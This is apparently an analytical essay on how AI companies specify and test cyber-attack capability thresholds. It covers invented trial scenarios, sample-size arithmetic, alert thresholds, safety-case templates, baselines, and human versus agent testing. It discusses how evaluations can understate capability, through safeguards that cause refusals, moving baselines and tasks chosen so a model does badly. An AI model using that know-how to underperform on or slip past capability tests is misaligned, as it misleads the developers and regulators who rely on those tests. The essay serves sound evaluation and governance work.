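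Google DeepMind answers that the science isn't ready for mechanical rules. It acknowledges in version 3.1 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It says it runs tests designed to give early warning, involves internal and external experts when a model gets close to a capability level, and requires a written argument that the risk is acceptable before it widely releases a model that has reached one. This position has some merit, because a company that had committed in 2024 to a fixed score on capture-the-flag challenges would now have a test that nearly every leading model passes, whether or not amateurs could use those models to attack a power grid.

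The companies have also made decisions against their immediate commercial interest. OpenAI restricted functions that customers would have paid for, and Google delayed Argon's general release by about two weeks. These decisions are evidence of good faith, although calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. They don't help outsiders check a company's conclusion that a model is below a level and can be released without the extra safeguards. To check that, outsiders would need access to the model without its safeguards and to the evidence behind the company's conclusion.

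Google DeepMind gives a reason for common rules when it writes that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them. Under its framework, it can also take competitors' weaker protections into account when it decides what is acceptable. A company that adopts such safeguards first therefore takes on the burden of them while attackers can turn to another company's model.

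## How to specify a capability level that can be tested

A capability level is testable if two research teams working separately would agree on which results count as reaching it. Many current levels would fail that standard. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that several of its members' cyber levels depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so each developer has to judge how much uplift meets the level. It also found little agreement on what counts as "state of the art" security for a target.

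Companies' written capability levels agree less about amateurs than the Forum suggests. The Forum says the levels usually describe either AI that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. But in its table of six companies' levels, only Microsoft's mention low-skilled attackers, and Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled" one.

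### Eight things to fix

A capability level for amateurs has to specify the user's skill, the form of AI help, the target and its defences, the baseline, the time and money allowed, the success rate, the harm, and whether the model's safeguards are on.

In this example, the capability level and all the results are invented. A model reaches the level if at least 10 per cent of novices complete a defended cyber range within 40 hours with its help, against 1 per cent without AI. A new model reaches the level because 12 per cent of novices succeed with it. The table adds the missing details and then changes one component at a time.

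| Component | As specified | After one change | Success with AI after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's skill | Some technical background, no security training | No technical background | 4% |
| Form of AI help | An agent that runs commands | A chatbot that gives advice | 3% |
| Target and defences | A small plant with automatic alarms and one defender | The same plant with a full security team | 2% |
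| Baseline | Search engine and free hacking tools; 1% succeed | The same plus a free older model; 11% succeed | 12% |
| Time and money | 40 hours and $1,000 | 8 hours and $100 | 3% |
| Success rate | At least 10% | At least 20% | 12% |
| Harm | Control of one pumping station | Loss of the town's water for a day | 2% |
| Safeguards | Off | On | 1% |

Each of these changes reverses the verdict, even though the model is the same. Some of them have had a similar effect in real tests. In RAND's test, for example, participants using chatbots mostly failed the harder challenges, which a coding agent then solved in under an hour.

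Computing budget is part of the money allowed, and it can decide the result. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on an office range and an industrial range. Each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A test of whether a model can complete a range therefore has to specify the budget.

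The number of attempts matters in the same way. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt would usually fail a test that allowed one attempt, but almost certainly pass one that allowed 200 independent attempts. Google made up to 200 attempts at a challenge when it tested Gemini 3 Pro.

Safeguards can make models impossible to compare. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well a specialised model without safeguards could find serious flaws in complex software such as web browsers. It noted that competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 refused the tasks. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguard. The Forum says that developers often test before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and again close to release, so a capability level should specify which of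 these results counts.

Harm is the hardest component to specify, because an attack on a range doesn't cut off anyone's water. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths. The level could be defined by an outcome that the range can record, such as control of the water pumps for 24 hours. Whoever sets the level would then have to argue separately that the same outcome at real plants would cause harm on the chosen scale.

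### How many people the trial needs

To test the invented level, researchers would randomly divide novices into a group with AI and a group without. They want a trial large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its "power"), and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

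n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²,

where p is the success rate with AI, q the rate without, and m the average of the two. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power.

With p = 0.10, q = 0.01 and m = 0.055, the numerator is about 0.81 and the denominator is 0.0081, so each group needs about 100 people. The formula is an approximation and is least accurate when one group may have only one success. An exact test would require somewhat more people.

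A smaller trial could easily miss the effect. With 40 people in each group, the same formula gives only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. RAND's trial, with about 78 people in each group, would have been too small to test this level even if all of them had been novices.

A trial can detect a difference without showing that the model reached the level. If 10 of 100 people succeed with AI, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below the 10 per cent threshold. The whole interval would be above the threshold with at least 17 successes and below it with 4 or fewer. Results from 5 to 16 are inconclusive, so the specification needs a rule for them. Ten successes are enough if a model counts as reaching the level unless the evidence rules it out, but not if the evidence has to prove that the model reached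 it.

A small trial can show that a model has reached a capability level if the effect is large, but it can't give much assurance that a model hasn't reached it. If 10 of 20 novices succeeded, the confidence interval would run from about 27 to 73 per cent, far above the threshold. If none of the 20 succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

### The cost of testing severe scenarios

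Two hundred people working for up to 40 hours each would spend up to 8,000 hours on the trial, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Each participant would also need a copy of the range, and the defenders would have to watch all of them.

A realistic severe attack would take longer and succeed less often. If the capability level were set at a success rate of 1 per cent with AI against 0.1 per cent without, a trial would need about 1,060 people in each group. Even with a limit of 40 hours per person, the two groups together would spend up to 85,000 hours. Nobody is likely to run such a trial for every new model. Yet a 1 per cent success rate could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

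Researchers can reduce the cost of a trial by testing only the bottleneck. If 20 per cent of novices get through the hardest stage without AI and 60 per cent with it, about 23 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Forum recommends similar "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware or moving through a network. But if participants would also have failed at a later stage, such as operating the plant's equipment, the trial would exaggerate what the model lets them do.

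### Alert thresholds and safety margins

A company that waits for a model to reach a capability level before preparing safeguards may be too late. To give earlier warning, it can set an alert threshold, which is a result below that level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework says that an alert threshold should flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment, and that the threshold may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. The gap between the alert threshold and the capability level is the safety buffer.

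The buffer should depend on how fast models improve and how often the company checks. Suppose the success rate in the invented level doubles every four months and the company assesses its models every six months. The rate could then rise by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between assessments. The alert should therefore go off at about 3.5 per cent, or lower to allow for measurement error. A human trial would need about 550 novices in each group to distinguish 3.5 per cent from 1 per cent, so companies need cheaper tests for alerts, even if a human trial decides whether the model has reached the level.

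In Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model solved 11 of the 12 hard single-skill challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. But it finished none of the 13 complete attacks, so Google concluded that it hadn't reached the level.

The report also describes a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests and in Google's understanding of how attacks happen. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it says so and applies safeguards as if the model had. This is the right rule for a doubtful result, but its effect depends on what evidence Google accepts as ruling the level out.

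The score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone, and the evidence is stronger the more attempts the model made at each challenge. Failing a challenge in all of 200 independent attempts suggests a true success rate below about 2 per cent on that challenge, but failing in all of 10 leaves much more doubt.

The score is weaker evidence about Google's level as written, which concerns uplift. A model that fails at one step of a complete attack could still save a skilled attacker months of work, because the attacker can do that step themselves. Since an amateur often can't, the complete attacks were a better test of the 2024 question about amateurs than of the level Google was applying. Outside testers also found that the model did better on easy tasks than hard ones, which Google considered consistent with its own results.

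Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for this level before Gemini 3 Pro did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it and had stronger cyber abilities, but was still below the level itself, according to an excerpt from its model card on the website ConductAtlas. Once every new model reaches the alert threshold, the threshold no longer helps to tell them apart, and the decision depends on the harder tests.

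Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the capability level. It may also lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. Raising the threshold is reasonable when the old test has become too easy, but it could also hide a shrinking safety buffer. A company could address this by publishing the old and new thresholds with the reason for the change.

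The company can also add safeguards without announcing that a model has reached a level. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash launched in July 2026 with stronger protections against cyber misuse.

### Arguing from a risk to a test result

A company that says its model is below a capability level needs an argument connecting its test scores to the harm. Other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, write these arguments as "safety cases". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write one for cyberattacks. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called.

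Their template is an "inability" argument, which means it tries to show that a model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. It runs through four steps:

1. **Objective.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk model.** The developer names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" tries to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
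3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, here capture-the-flag challenges on finding and exploiting flaws.
4. **Result.** With the model's help, the attacker performs no better on these tasks than their own tier should. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The template defines attackers more specifically than most company levels do. Its technical non-experts and apprentices match the skill levels in AISI's tests, and a technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks for the attack. A lower tier covers people with no technical skill, such as a disgruntled worker.

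Each step down the list needs an assumption that the developer has to defend. The step from the objective to the risk models assumes that the developer has found all the important risk models. The step from there to the proxy tasks assumes that an AI model that fails the tasks would also fail in a real attack. The step from the tasks to the result assumes that the testers got the AI model to perform as well as it can. The template also includes "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a company under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on.

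To set the passing score, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without AI. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this in experiments, although volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination. They say a shortage of reliable human data makes the whole safety case less credible.

Under the template, the developer starts with the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model unable to help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. AI ability is often too uneven for this assumption to hold, as the BountyBench results showed. The example also assumes that the attacker needs to find flaws, but some people who attacked water systems got in through exposed controllers with factory passwords. A sound safety case would need a separate risk model for such targets.

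Tests also can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan for taking the model offline quickly. That plan wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it.

The researchers acknowledge that their claims are either true or false, while a developer can be more or less confident in each one. If an argument depends on six independent claims and the developer is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all six are true is only 53 per cent. A developer who wrote down its confidence in each claim would at least see which one most needed better evidence.

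Companies can no longer make an inability argument for every model. OpenAI has classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so it has to base its case for releasing the model on safeguards and restricted access. The template is still useful for weaker models, and its first three steps would also help a company test whether its safeguards stop the attackers it is worried about.

### Capability or expected harm

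Companies disagree about whether a level should describe what a model can do or how much harm it would add. The Forum compares several options, including the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but is an unreliable guide to danger. People care about expected harm, but estimates of it are complex and uncertain. Capability falls between the two, and most companies use it.

The best argument for defining a capability level by expected harm is that a high test score may not make the world more dangerous, particularly if defenders also improve. Google makes this argument in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The drawback is that outsiders can check a test score much more easily than a judgement about calibration, as the same report shows. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gemini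 3 Pro did not, under a revised framework that Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. The newer model did better on some of the biology tests, so its lower rating seems to come at least partly from the new standard, though the revision may well have been an improvement.

Goemans and colleagues expressed the risk limit in their template in words because nobody could yet reliably evaluate whether a model exceeds a numerical limit. Published risk models support this choice, because their estimates are so uncertain that a company could defend almost any verdict on whether its model is over such a limit.

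It is therefore better to use capability as the trigger, and to use expected harm to decide where to set the trigger and what to do after a model reaches it. The Forum's 2025 report describes a way to do this with two thresholds. A model that reaches the "enabling capability threshold" is assessed more closely, and a second threshold determines whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. A company can still decide that a capable model is safe to release, but it must first acknowledge that the model is capable.

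### A fixed or a moving baseline

With a fixed baseline, evaluators compare every model with the tools available on one date, while with a moving baseline they compare each model with the tools available when it is released. When the Forum surveyed its members in 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with existing tools, and Microsoft and Meta explicitly included other AI models among those tools.

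The Forum calls the build-up of small increases under a moving baseline "risk creep". If ten models each add one percentage point to novices' success rate, a company that worries only about increases of two points or more won't worry about any of them. An irresponsible developer can also move the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

A fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually stops describing the alternatives attackers actually have.

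Uplift is easier to detect against a fixed baseline than a moving one. If novices succeed 4 per cent of the time with a free older model (the moving baseline) and 5 per cent with a new one, a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to detect the difference. Against a fixed baseline of 1 per cent, it would need fewer than 300 in each group. A company that used a moving baseline could therefore nearly always report that it had found no significant uplift.

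A company should therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached the level, and it can consider competitors' models when it decides about release. OpenAI's framework sets useful conditions for the release decision. As the Forum describes it, OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection, but only if it confirms that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor.

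### Human trials or agent tests

Only a trial with people can directly measure whether amateurs succeed with AI, including how often they fail to install the model, misunderstand it or give up. But trials are expensive, and so slow that RAND's results were out of date before it published them. Participants also don't face prison or have a real attacker's motives.

Agent tests are quick and easy to repeat. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $17,000 at the median cost per run. Goemans and colleagues add that an agent may do better than a person who asks a chatbot for advice, so a trial of chatbot users alone could miss the most dangerous use of a model.

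Agent tests also have weaknesses. Specialists usually run them, and the Forum notes that results are hard to compare between developers because testers give their models different tools and instructions. The agent also gets a clear objective, while a real attacker may have to work out what to aim for.

The evidence needed to decide whether a model has reached the amateur level depends on how an agent performs on a defended range. If the agent reliably completes the range from a short instruction, its user needs little skill, and the company should treat the model as having reached that level unless it can show that novices can't operate the agent. A trial with 20 or 30 people could test this, because the effect would be large. If the agent completes only part of the attack, people might still be able to do the rest, and a larger trial is worth running. If it fails even at the early stages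 with a generous budget, a human trial is unlikely to find much, although a test on a poorly defended target would still be sensible.

This order uses human trials where they add the most information, but it requires test ranges with defenders and industrial equipment. Without those, an agent's success shows that an amateur could attack an unwatched network, but researchers would still have to argue that the same agent could cut off a town's water.
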